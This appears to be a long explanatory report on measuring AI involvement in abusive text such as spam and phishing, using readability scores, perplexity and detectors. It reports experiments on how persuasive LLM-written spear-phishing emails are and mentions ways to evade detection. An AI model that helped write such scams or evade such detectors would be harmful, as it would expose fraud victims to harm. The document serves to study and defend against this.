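# Can surface features of text show AI involvement in harmful content?

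## What is being measured, and what would make the measure valid

A large language model (LLM) is a program that can write because it has learned to predict the next piece of text. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with an internet connection has been able to use one, including people who send spam, run frauds or spread propaganda. How much of this abusive text involves AI matters to the companies that filter it, the police and governments, and it is hard to find out. Investigators have the message, but usually no record of whether the sender typed it, used an LLM to fix the spelling, or had an LLM write all of it.

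Analysts try to infer how a text was produced by comparing its surface features, which are properties of the text alone, with those of texts of known origin. Complexity scores estimate how hard a text is to read, mostly from the length of its words and sentences. Predictability scores measure how easily a language model could have guessed each word from the words before it. Marker words are words and phrases that LLMs use more often than people did before LLMs. All of these are proxies, because analysts cannot observe directly how the text was produced.

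*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes inferring how a text was written as an inverse problem, in which the analyst has to reconstruct the text's history from the traces left in it. It deals mostly with student essays, where a teacher can go from "this resembles machine text" to "AI wrote it" to "this student broke the rules", though each step needs additional evidence. Researchers studying abusive text can make similar inferences without the evidence each one needs.

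### Four claims that sound alike

- An LLM wrote this message.
- LLMs wrote a certain share of all abusive messages.
- That share is rising.
- AI has made abuse more common, or more effective.

Suppose a phishing email (a message that tries to trick the reader into clicking a link or giving up a password) still has a chatbot's offer of "a more persuasive version" at the top. That email almost certainly came from a chatbot, but we can learn almost nothing from it about the share of phishing emails that do, because careful senders delete such lines. To estimate that share, an analyst needs a defined population and a way to score a fair sample of it, and the result holds only for that population. For example, an estimate based on the spam that one company's filters caught doesn't cover the spam they missed.

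To show that the share of AI-generated text is rising, a study needs a measure that works equally well at both dates. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, scored more than five million web pages from 2019 to 2026 with detectors, which are programs that score a text for AI involvement and flag it above a threshold. Over those years, the share of pages with 300 words or more rose from 49% to 54%. Detectors work worst on short texts, so the flagged share would rise gradually even if AI use stayed constant. Visokay and colleagues adjusted for length, unlike studies that simply plot the flagged share over time.

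A rising AI share also doesn't mean more abuse. If a spammer who sends 10,000 emails a day replaces half of his old templates with LLM-written ones, the AI share of his output goes from zero to 50%, while the number of emails, and perhaps of victims, stays the same. To learn about effects on victims, researchers have to run experiments. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested four kinds of email on 101 recruited participants. Old scam emails from online databases had a click rate of 12%, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails with some human help. The paper also calculates that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. That is a good reason to expect more phishing, but the figure comes from a model of incentives, not a count of attacks.

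*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* reports a larger experiment, with 7,700 participants. LLM-written emails that used personal information from web searches had almost three times the click rate of generic phishing emails, whether humans or LLMs had written the generic ones. A count of AI-written emails would not distinguish the personalised LLM emails from the generic ones.

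One study estimated that LLMs wrote about half of the spam in one security company's data by April 2025, and news coverage of this estimate conflated several of these claims. TechRadar's *Major spam email warning* gave the figure as 51% in the text but as "almost all of your junk mail" in the headline. The OECD's *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025), an AI-generated summary in its incident database, extended the estimate to "all spam and malicious emails" and added that cybercrime risks were increasing. Yet TechRadar also reported that criminals showed little eagerness to use AI for business email compromise, fraud in which an email impersonates a colleague or supplier to obtain money or data. In a Columbia Engineering press release, the study's lead author said that attackers mainly used AI to fix typos and grammar and had not changed their strategies.

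The share of abuse that involves AI also differs from the share of AI text that is abusive. Suppose 10,000 of a million messages are abusive, and LLMs were used in 5,000 of the abusive messages and 200,000 of the ordinary ones. Half of the abuse then involves AI, but about 2.4% of the AI text is abusive. A filter that blocked all AI text would stop 5,000 abusive messages and 200,000 ordinary ones. *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of detectors on disaster posts, gives a concrete case in which a human can post a false rumour and a genuine victim may use an LLM to translate a message.

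### A hidden quantity with degrees

AI involvement, in its broadest sense, is any use of an LLM in producing a text, from correcting the grammar to writing all of it. Schnell describes writers who use AI to different degrees. One drafts alone and asks only for grammar fixes, another accepts an AI outline but writes every sentence, and a third supplies the argument, gets a machine draft and rebuilds every paragraph. Schnell uses $Z$ for the full history of a text and $X$ for the finished words. A dataset with the labels "AI" and "human" applies some rule $Y = g(Z)$ that reduces this history to a single bit, and a detector predicts $Y$ from $X$. The predictions can be very accurate even if $g$ is the wrong rule for the question at hand.

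The prevalence of AI involvement is the share of a defined population of texts that has it, and it depends heavily on the choice of $g$. If LLMs wrote 100 out of 1,000 fraud emails from scratch and polished or translated another 300, the prevalence is 10% under a narrow definition that counts only the emails written from scratch and 40% under a broad one that counts all 400. Visokay and colleagues use a broad definition, counting text that language models generated or revised, and estimate that the prevalence among web pages was about 24% in August 2026.

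Detectors do not match either definition very well. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, took 300 human texts written before LLMs were widely used, had five LLMs polish them to different degrees, and ran twelve detectors on the results. GLTR, which is based on word predictability, flagged 6.8% of the untouched texts and 41% of those given an "extremely minor" polish by GPT-4o. RoBERTa-large, a trained classifier, flagged 47.7% of the texts with minor polishing and 52.0% of those with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% of texts where the LLM was told to change 1% of the words, and 9.6% where it was told to change 75%. Whether the flags on lightly polished texts are mistakes depends on $g$. Saha and Feizi count them as false positives, but under the broad definition they are correct. The more serious problem is that RoBERTa-large and Fast-DetectGPT flagged nearly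 the same share of texts when the LLM was told to do much more of the work.

AI editing and AI generation may not lie on a single scale. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, computed 14 surface features for 45,000 human and AI-generated texts and for 273,420 AI edits of human texts. Generated text stood out for its lexical diversity (how varied the vocabulary is), which was two standard deviations above the human average, and its entropy (how evenly a text spreads its use over the words it contains), which was one standard deviation above. Edited texts were only slightly more diverse than their originals and had lower entropy. An analyst who learned from generated text to treat high entropy as a sign of AI would therefore misread the lower entropy of AI-polished spam as a sign of human writing. The study used Wikipedia,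 WikiHow, arXiv abstracts and Reddit posts, so the size of the effect in spam is unknown.

The words of a text do carry information about the degree of AI editing, even if the usual surface features lose much of it. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports on simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations as it processes a text. Although the classifiers were trained only on the labels "human" and "machine", their scores rose steadily with the amount of AI editing. But degree here means how far the edited text departs from the original. If an LLM planned a scam and a person wrote it up, there is no original text to compare it with. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) makes the more general point that the same text can result from different kinds of AI use, and that finer categories cannot resolve this ambiguity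 from the final text alone.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same problem earlier, since nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly either. They call such a postulated attribute a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is said to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, held that the question arises whenever no available standard is "entirely adequate to define the quality to be measured". In their example, a test score correlates with how much a student's palms sweat on hearing of a failed exam. The correlation alone needs no defence, but the claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs other kinds of evidence, because the test might instead measure something like academic ambition. Similarly, a study can find that a feature is higher in ChatGPT's output than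 in old emails, but the claim that this feature measures AI involvement in spam is an interpretation that needs further evidence.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Messick stressed that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. The same text feature can therefore support an estimate of AI involvement in this month's spam but not a claim about how that involvement is changing over time. Messick also named two ways a measure can fail. It can be too narrow and miss part of the construct it is meant to measure, as when a detector trained on fully generated text misses text that AI only translated. It can also be too broad and pick up unrelated things.

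*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied these ideas to computer systems. The usual tests give roughly the following results for surface features.

**Agreement with other measures.** Two instruments that measure the same thing should give correlated readings, but their agreement is informative only if they could have disagreed. Visokay and colleagues were already using Open Pangram, and they chose not to count the commercial detector Pangram 4 as a second opinion because the two detectors' errors were too closely correlated. Jacobs and Wallach describe a similar problem in criminal justice, where risk scores that all use arrests as a stand-in for crimes will tend to agree, which hides the mistake they share.

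**Agreement with an outside criterion.** Ideally, researchers would test detectors on abusive texts of known origin. Messages from before ChatGPT are almost certainly human, and researchers use them as negative controls. They generally have to generate the AI examples with their own prompts, and a fraudster may well prompt differently. High accuracy on such collections is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues trained classifiers on 30 linguistic features and reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed texts and false alarms, at best 1) of 0.97 on one benchmark and 0.80 on another. Accuracy dropped sharply when they applied a classifier to texts from a different source, and the features that drove the decisions differed markedly between the benchmarks. The classifiers had apparently learned a good deal that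 was specific to the datasets. Cronbach and Meehl might have doubted the high scores from the start, since they thought that too close a match between a test and a group label was itself a sign of some invalidity.

For the measure to be valid, the feature should not change when the topic, the genre or the writer's first language changes but AI use does not. Jacobs and Wallach give a medical example of this failure. Programs that pick patients for extra care often use expected costs as a proxy for need, but patients with less access to care have lower costs for the same illness. In one such model, only 18% of the patients picked were Black.

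A measure should give similar readings for the same input from one year to the next. Jacobs and Wallach mention an experienced teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. They add that a change in readings can also reflect a real change in what is being measured, as when people shrink with age. This makes shifts in text features hard to interpret, because growing AI use would shift a feature between 2022 and 2025, but so could a change in what spammers are selling.

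### Why a total can be right when the verdicts are wrong

How much harm an imperfect measure does depends on whether anyone needs a verdict on one message or a total for many. Three quantities describe the situation: the prevalence, the detector's sensitivity (the share of AI-involved texts that it flags) and its false positive rate (the share of human-written texts that it flags). Some papers report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. Schnell works through a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate, on 10,000 essays of which AI generated 1%:

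| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Human-written | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All essays | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags are correct, about 16%. If AI had generated half of the essays, 4,750 of the same detector's 5,000 flags would be correct, or 95%. The share of essays flagged in the table is also misleading, because at 5.9% it is almost six times the true prevalence.

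Better engineering can help only up to a point. Let $P_H(x)$ be the probability that a human writer produces the text $x$, and $P_A(x)$ the probability that an LLM does. If both sources are equally likely, Schnell shows, the lowest error rate any detector can reach is

$$R_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 - \mathrm{TV}\right], \qquad \mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \left|P_H(x) - P_A(x)\right|.$$

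The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the two sources produce each text with the same probability and 1 when no text could come from both. At a TV of 0.4, even the best possible detector is wrong 30% of the time.

A detector too inaccurate to justify accusing anyone can still give a good estimate of how many messages LLMs wrote. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 20%, and LLMs wrote 3,000 of 10,000 messages. It will flag about 1,800 AI messages and 1,400 human ones, so 44% of its flags are wrong. But replacing a human message with an AI one adds 0.4 flags on average, so 3,200 flags imply about 3,000 AI messages. Chance variation in the individual verdicts typically shifts the estimated AI share by only about one percentage point. Some methods estimate this share without classifying individual messages. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language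 Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes one that estimates how often human and AI texts use each word, then finds the AI share that best fits the whole collection.

All of this requires knowing the detector's error rates for the population in question. Suppose its false positive rate is 20% on the texts used to calibrate it but 25% on human-written spam, perhaps because spam is formulaic. It now flags about 3,550 messages, and the analyst concludes that LLMs wrote 39% of them instead of 30%. Collecting a million messages would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

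Jacobs and Wallach use height to explain the difference between random and systematic error. Each measurement of a person's height is $\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$, the true height plus an error. If the errors scatter around zero, the average of many measurements converges on $h$. But on dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. Averaging a thousand profiles does not remove the exaggeration, and comparing men's and women's averages overstates the height gap between them.

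Spam adds a complication because a campaign may send one template 2,000 times with small changes. A detector that misjudges the template will probably misjudge nearly all of the copies, so a test on ten thousand messages from five templates provides closer to five independent observations than ten thousand.

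## Readability and linguistic complexity scores

Readability formulas turn counts of words, sentences and syllables into a complexity score. These scores are among the oldest surface features and the easiest to compute, and a short program can score millions of emails. If AI now helps fraudsters who used to send clumsy messages write fluently, as is commonly believed, their emails should become longer and more elaborate, and their complexity scores should rise. Whether a rise points to AI depends on what the formulas measure and where LLM text falls on their scales.

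### Three formulas

The best known of them, Flesch Reading Ease, dates from 1948:

$$\text{Reading Ease} = 206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Higher Flesch Reading Ease scores mean easier text, and most ordinary prose scores between 0 and 100. *Measuring and Explaining Political Sophistication through Textual Complexity* (Benoit, Munger and Spirling, 2019) describes how Rudolf Flesch developed the measure. He started from the average school grade of pupils who could answer at least 75% of some multiple-choice questions about a text, and converted it to a scale from 0 to 100. He then used regression, which finds the weights that best predict one quantity from others, to predict the converted score from sentence length and word length.

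The Flesch-Kincaid grade uses the same two ratios but gives the result as a US school grade, so higher scores mean harder text:

$$\text{Grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues developed the Flesch-Kincaid grade level formula for the US Navy in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (1975), because the Navy's manuals were too hard for many of the people who had to use them. They gave 531 enlisted students a reading test that assigned each one a school grade. Each student then read nine of 18 passages from training manuals, with every fifth word missing, and tried to fill the gaps. A passage's grade was the reading level at which half of the students filled at least 35% of the gaps correctly. The formula uses the weights that best predicted those 18 grades.

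The Gunning fog index, from 1952, replaces syllables per word with the share of complex words, meaning words of three or more syllables:

$$\text{Fog} = 0.4\left[\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 100\,\frac{\text{complex words}}{\text{words}}\right]$$

Its result also reads as a school grade. (The "Fog Count" that Kincaid and colleagues recalculated is a different formula.)

All three formulas predict readers' comprehension. The data behind Flesch's and Kincaid's weights covered readers and passages, but not how the passages were written. Linking a readability score to AI involvement therefore requires new evidence.

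### What one full stop does

The line "Your account has been suspended please verify your details to avoid closure" could come from a phishing email. It has 12 words and 20 syllables, so as a single sentence its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 12 + 11.8 × 20/12 − 15.59, or 8.8. Adding a full stop after "suspended" cuts the average sentence length from 12 words to 6 and lowers the grade to 6.4.

| | One sentence | Full stop after "suspended" |
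|---|---|---|
| Flesch Reading Ease (higher is easier) | 53.7 | 59.7 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade (higher is harder) | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Gunning fog (higher is harder) | 11.5 | 9.1 |

Both versions use the same words. If a fraudster asked an LLM to correct the message, it would almost certainly add the full stop, which would lower the complexity score. If the fraudster asked instead for a formal letter from a bank, the score would probably go up. An analyst who treated rising complexity as a sign of AI would count the corrected message as evidence against AI involvement.

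Kincaid and colleagues noted that a writer can easily lower the grade by cutting sentences in two, whereas word length is harder to manipulate. They kept sentence length in the formula because it improved the predictions. In another formula that they refitted to the same passages, adding sentence length raised the share of variation in difficulty explained from 41.6% to 57.6%.

The effect is largest in short messages, which are common in fraud. An extra full stop lowers the Flesch-Kincaid grade by 2.3 in the 12-word message, but by about 0.6 in a ten-sentence text of 170 words, the average length of the Navy passages. Flesch-Kincaid grades for text messages would mostly reflect punctuation habits.

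Programs that calculate the fog index don't all count complex words in the same way. Gunning's rules leave out verbs that reach three syllables only by adding "-ed", such as "suspended". A program that follows the rules gives the one-sentence version a fog index of 8.1, while a program that simply counts syllables gives it 11.5. Two security companies could therefore report fog scores more than three grades apart for the same spam.

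The formulas are rough even for the texts they were made for. Kincaid and colleagues wrote that readability formulas are accurate only to within one grade level, and some of their own formula's errors were much larger. It gave a passage on rope construction a grade of 11.8, but the sailors' results put it at 16.1. For a passage on when to salute, the formula gave 9.3 and the sailors' results 5.8. The formula had been fitted to both passages, so it would probably do worse on new material.

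### How well the scores measure difficulty

Researchers in education and technical writing raised doubts about readability formulas early. Bruce, Rubin and Starr (1981), in *Why Readability Formulas Fail*, acknowledged the appeal of a simple formula and noted that many groups were already using one wherever they thought they needed to estimate text complexity. Redish and Selzer (1985), in *Place of Readability Formulas in Technical Communication*, called the formulas inadequate for adult readers, objected to their use in settings where they had no research base, and recommended testing documents on users instead. In a later literature review, *Readability formulas have even more limitations than Klare discusses* (2000), Redish added that the formulas leave out differences between readers and the effects of content and layout.

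Some failures of readability formulas are easy to see. UXmatters' *Readability Formulas* (2019) compares "I wave my hand" with "I waive my rights". Most formulas score the two sentences the same, though far more readers know the word "wave" than "waive".

*Readability Is a Four Letter Word* raises an objection that matters more for detecting AI, which is that short words and sentences correlate with easy reading but do not cause it. The correlation may exist because human authors tend to put difficult ideas into long sentences and specialist vocabulary. An LLM can easily separate style from content, for instance by writing three formal paragraphs about a missed parcel, so the correlation that made the formulas useful may be weaker in the texts analysts want to identify.

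*Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025), the most recent broad test, compares 15 popular readability measures and six newer, model-based ones with human judgments on five English datasets. It measures agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when a score puts the texts in the same order as the human judges and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The Flesch grade reached 0.58 on a small set of human-written explanations, 0.40 on school science texts, 0.37 on explanations by GPT-4 and only 0.15 on summaries of scientific papers. On the fifth dataset the correlation was −0.36, apparently because its labels measure ease instead of difficulty. On four of the five datasets, a plain count, such as the number of difficult words, did about as well as the popular formulas or better. LLMs that rated the texts directly did best, with correlations of up to 0.73.

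Belem and colleagues also looked at why people had judged 90 of the GPT-4 explanations to be at elementary, high school or graduate level. Wording was the most common reason, but people also mentioned the school year in which a topic is usually taught and whether the text used examples a small child would follow, which syllable counts don't measure.

#### Company filings

Finance researchers adopted the fog index to measure how clearly companies write their annual reports, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) considered using it to find badly written ones. In *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures*, Loughran and McDonald (2014) tested whether the index worked for these reports. They found that the "complex" words were mostly ordinary business words such as "company", "operations" and "management", which they did not expect to confuse anyone who reads company reports.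 Sentence length was a reasonable measure in principle but hard to compute in financial documents.

Phishing emails that imitate banks have the same problem. "Security", "verify" and "immediately" all count as complex words, though any bank customer knows them. Emails also contain addresses, buttons, lists and signature blocks, and a program has to decide where sentences begin and end. An increase in bank impersonation would raise the fog index even if there were no change in who or what writes the emails.

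Loughran and McDonald proposed a cruder proxy for readability, the size of the computer file. They tested it against the expected effects of a report that is hard to digest. After companies filed larger reports, their share prices were more volatile, and analysts' forecasts differed more from each other and were further from the actual earnings. They did not expect file size to work for news articles or press releases. In a later review, Loughran and McDonald (2021), in *Textual Analysis in Finance*, suggested that the field should move from readability towards measuring complexity. They had checked their proxy against outcomes in the kind of document they were studying, and studies of complexity in spam would have to do the same. The outcome there would be a record of how senders wrote the messages, which spam analysts rarely have.

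#### Presidential speeches

Political scientists had used the same formulas to argue that political language was becoming simpler. Benoit and colleagues had crowd workers make nearly 20,000 comparisons between two short passages, mostly from US presidents' State of the Union addresses, and choose the easier one. Flesch Reading Ease with its original weights predicted 71.9% of the choices, compared with 50% for guessing. The same two inputs with new weights predicted 73.7%, and the best new model predicted 74.1%. That model's inputs included how rare the passage's rarest word was in the decade of the speech.

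The small gain from refitting is somewhat reassuring about the formulas, at least for averages over many texts, but individual scores can still be badly wrong. Benoit and colleagues compared an 1889 sentence by Grover Cleveland with one by Barack Obama. Cleveland's has a Flesch score of about 67 and Obama's about 50, so Cleveland's looks much easier even though it contains the rare word "cession", which their own model took into account.

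They also compared spoken and written addresses that the president delivered on the same day and on the same topics in seven of the years between 1945 and 1980. The model's estimated probability that the spoken version was easier was between 0.54 and 0.64. They speculate that addresses may have become easier partly because presidents now give them as speeches. A change of medium can also affect trends in abusive text. If a fraud gang moves from emails to text messages, the average complexity of its writing will change even if the same person writes everything.

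### Does LLM text score higher?

To turn a complexity score into an estimate of AI use, an analyst needs to know the average score of human-written and LLM-written messages in the population. Call these averages $\mu_H$ and $\mu_A$. If a share $p$ of the messages comes from LLMs, the average of the whole collection is

$$m = (1-p)\,\mu_H + p\,\mu_A, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{m-\mu_H}{\mu_A-\mu_H}.$$

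If human phishing emails average grade 8, LLM emails average grade 11 and this month's emails average grade 9, the formula gives an AI share of one third. If the senders asked their chatbots for plain English and LLM emails average 9.5 instead, the estimate rises to two thirds. If LLM emails average 11 but human emails now average 8.5, the estimate is 20%. When human and LLM emails have the same average, the average score can't be used to estimate the AI share.

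The evidence suggests that $\mu_A$ is not a fixed number. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) asked LLMs to explain 207 subjects to a student and changed only the description of the student in the prompt. They scored each explanation by averaging the Flesch-Kincaid grade, the fog index and the Coleman-Liau index, which uses letters instead of syllables. For GPT-4o, the scores rose clearly as the student went from "beginner" to "average" to "expert". They also shifted when the prompt mentioned the student's income or disability. The study was about bias in education, but it shows that changing one word in a prompt can change the complexity of LLM text. A fraudster's message to pensioners will probably score differently from one to a finance director, even if the same model writes both.

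A text can be more complex by one measure and simpler by another. In the data that Belem and colleagues used, GPT-4's answers to "why" questions averaged 144 words in about 7 sentences, and the human-written answers averaged 99 words in about 4. GPT-4's answers therefore look more complex by text length but slightly simpler by sentence length, at roughly 21 words per sentence compared with 23. This comparison is rough, since it covers one kind of text and only 117 human answers, and GPT-4 had to write for three reading levels. The correlation between text length and the difficulty that people perceived was also higher for GPT-4's answers (0.46) than for the human answers (0.15).

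I have found no sign in these results of a stable direction across genres and prompts.

LLM text does not seem to have a consistent level of readability. The classifiers that Pudasaini and colleagues trained fit with this, since the features that identified AI text differed between the two benchmarks.

### The Darktrace figures

The best-known use of linguistic complexity as evidence of AI in crime came from Darktrace, a cybersecurity company that sells email protection. On 1 April 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, *Email communications in the era of generative AI*, by Darktrace's chief product officer (Heinemeyer, 2023), reported a 135% increase in "novel social engineering attacks" across thousands of customers from January to February 2023. Social engineering means manipulating people instead of breaking into machines. Heinemeyer noted that the increase coincided with the widespread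 adoption of ChatGPT and wrote that it "suggests" generative AI was helping attackers write sophisticated, targeted emails at speed and scale.

He defined a novel attack as a phishing email that deviates strongly, in meaning and syntax, from other phishing emails. The details usually associated with the figure come from a separate analysis that Darktrace had published a few weeks earlier. Darktrace found that the number of email attacks on its customers had stayed steady since ChatGPT's release, that attacks relying on malicious links had declined, and that text volume, punctuation and sentence length had increased. Later accounts combined the figure with these findings. ITPro's *Novel social engineering attacks soar 135% amid uptake of generative AI*, for example, described the novel attacks themselves as having more text, longer sentences and more punctuation.

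A measure of how much an email deviates from other phishing emails can rise for many reasons besides AI use. The email might cover an unfamiliar topic or be unusually badly written. The measure also depends on what other attackers send. If most phishing emails came from LLMs, an LLM-written email would no longer stand out, and the count of novel attacks could fall while AI use was still growing. At best, such a count can show that a new way of writing has appeared, but not how common it has become.

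A 135% increase means the February count was 2.35 times the January count, but Heinemeyer's post gives neither count. The same percentage could describe a rise from 0.2% to 0.47% of all phishing emails or from 20% to 47%, so it can't be used on its own to estimate prevalence.

Heinemeyer was more cautious in an interview. According to IT Brew's *Phishers may already be using AI to improve their attacks*, he said that Darktrace could not demonstrate causation or correlation and did not want to fuel AI hype, although the timing fitted. The OECD's incident monitor, which collects news reports of harms from AI, nevertheless has an entry titled *Novel social engineering attacks surge by 135 percent driven by generative AI*. The entry's AI-generated summary says only that the trend "suggests" a role for AI, and a notice says that the entry does not represent the OECD's official views. But anyone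 who counts entries or reads only the titles will find a causal claim that Darktrace's own executive had declined to make.

The monitor's stated reasons for listing the case are the 135% figure and a Darktrace survey in which 82% of employees worried about AI-written scam emails. Employees' worry is poor evidence of what attackers are doing. In the same survey, 70% said they had noticed more scam emails and texts in the previous six months, but Darktrace's count of email attacks had been steady since ChatGPT came out.

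Techzine reports that Darktrace later saw another rise in novel social engineering attacks, of 35% between September and December 2023, but again could not confirm a connection to LLMs. Over the same months, phishing emails to Darktrace's customers rose by 14%, to 2,867,000 in December. If the novel attacks are part of that total, their share of it grew by about 18% (1.35/1.14 ≈ 1.18), and about two fifths of the 35% increase reflects a general rise in phishing.

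#### Rival explanations

AI may well have contributed to the jump in February 2023, but so may several other factors, most of which a security company could check for in its own records.

| Possible cause | Data that would help separate it from AI use |
|---|---|
| A yearly pattern, such as scams about tax returns | The same count for January and February of earlier years |
| A few very large campaigns | The number of distinct campaigns, after grouping near-identical emails |
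| A move from links and attachments to plain text | Complexity within emails that have no link or attachment |
| Replies inserted into stolen genuine conversations | Complexity of the newly written part alone |
| New groups of attackers, or better writers | Changes in the emails of groups that were active before and after |
| New software or new customers at Darktrace | One fixed version of the software, run on stored mail from the same customers |

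The move away from links and attachments is a serious alternative explanation for the rise in text volume, since Darktrace itself reported a decline in attacks using malicious links. According to ITPro, Microsoft in 2022 disabled VBA macros, small programs inside Office documents that attackers had used to install malware. Attackers who could no longer rely on an infected attachment had a reason to put more effort into persuasion, with or without a chatbot. An email that has to persuade someone to reply or pay usually needs more words than one that says "see attached invoice". If link emails average 60 words and plain-text scams average 150, and the share of plain-text scams rises from 20% to 40%, the average email grows by 23%, from 78 words to 96, though neither kind of email has changed.

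A change of writers could have a large effect too. Kakkonen (2012), in *TexComp*, scored English essays by Swedish students and by students at British universities, most of whom were native speakers, using a measure based on sentence length and the number of long words. The British essays averaged 61.3, which is 46% higher than the Swedish average of 42.1, although humans wrote both sets. The topics and levels of study also differed, so language was not the only cause. Professional editing can change a text's grade level as well.

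Even if other explanations were ruled out, showing AI involvement would still require positive evidence. The most useful evidence would be direct, such as chatbot phrases left in the emails or an LLM company's records of accounts linked to the attackers. Failing that, a company could follow the same groups of attackers over time. If groups that had written in one style for years all changed at about the same time, and in the same way that their old emails change when an LLM rewrites them, AI would be a much better explanation than a seasonal pattern.

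### The case for an early warning

Complexity scores can still be useful to someone who doesn't need to know the cause. Darktrace argued for looking at novelty partly because traditional email security tools, which rely on knowledge of past attacks, took an average of thirteen days to detect an attack after its launch, according to Heinemeyer. A sudden change in how phishing emails are written is a sign that filters based on last month's emails may be failing, whether the new emails come from a chatbot or a better human writer.

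Comparisons over short periods also avoid some of the problems with absolute scores. If a formula overstates the difficulty of every bank email by two grades, the error cancels out when an analyst compares February's bank emails with January's. This works only if the mix of emails stays roughly the same, which is more likely from one month to the next than over three years. Analysts also don't need labelled examples of AI text. In early 2023, few people could have known what LLM-written phishing looked like, but anyone with a mail archive could see that the emails had changed.

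Kakkonen's TexComp is a good model for this modest use. Its calibrated version compares a student's essay with others on the same topic and reports whether it is exceptional, without showing the score to the student or the teacher. A similar tool for phishing would flag when a month's emails differ from the usual range, and a person would then read a sample of them.

Too many alerts would make the system useless. Heinemeyer told IT Brew that Darktrace compares attacks on "hundreds of metrics". If a company tracked 300 independent measures and raised an alert whenever one reached a value expected by chance in only 1% of months, it would get about three false alerts a month on average. Choosing a few measures in advance and waiting to see whether a shift lasts a second month would remove most of these. The system would also miss AI use that leaves complexity unchanged, such as when a scammer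 tells an LLM to keep the errors in.

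## Perplexity and other predictability scores

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a given language model. Unlike readability formulas, which predate LLMs, it is calculated from the same kind of probabilities that LLMs use to write. LLM text tends to be more predictable than human text, so low perplexity is a plausible sign of AI involvement. But people also write predictable text, and it is common in spam and fraud.

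### The calculation

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To find the perplexity of a finished text, an analyst looks up the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and takes the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities. For a text of $L$ tokens,

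$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_L\right)^{-1/L}$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short phrase the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.01, the product is 1/100,000 and the perplexity is 17.8. Raising the last probability from 0.01 to 0.2 would lower the perplexity to 8.4, so one improbable token can double the score of a very short text.

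Researchers usually work with logarithms. The surprise of a token is $-\log p_i$, and the log-perplexity is the average surprise over the text. It is 1.04 for the first phrase and 2.88 for the second.

### Why LLM text tends to score low

An LLM chooses each token according to the probabilities it calculates. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko, 2024) describes a trade-off in that choice. Always taking the most likely token makes the text repetitive, but sampling from the whole vocabulary eventually produces an unsuitable token, because the many unlikely tokens together have a sizeable probability. Popular methods therefore sample only from the likely tokens, so the most surprising ones never appear. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a set total.

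To say what they mean, people sometimes need an unusual name or a local expression that a model would hardly ever pick. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) found that human texts used words outside the top 100 predictions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, 2.41 times as often as generated texts did.

Perplexity is an average, so it doesn't show how much the surprise varies within a text. Some detectors also measure variation, or burstiness. *DAMASHA* (2025) describes GPTZero, a commercial detector, as combining perplexity with burstiness, meaning variation in the length and structure of sentences. A text with sentences of 4, 31, 9 and 16 words has the same average sentence length as one with sentences of 14, 15, 16 and 15 words, but it is much burstier. These detectors treat evenness as a sign of AI. A phishing message with three sentences has only three lengths to compare, so its burstiness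 is mostly due to chance.

"Burstiness" has another meaning in research on propaganda. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) uses it for how closely a channel's posts cluster in time. There, high burstiness is a sign of coordinated campaigns, whereas in text detection low burstiness is a sign of AI.

### Attempts to improve on perplexity

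Plain perplexity has several weaknesses, and researchers spent the years from 2019 to 2024 trying to fix them one at a time.

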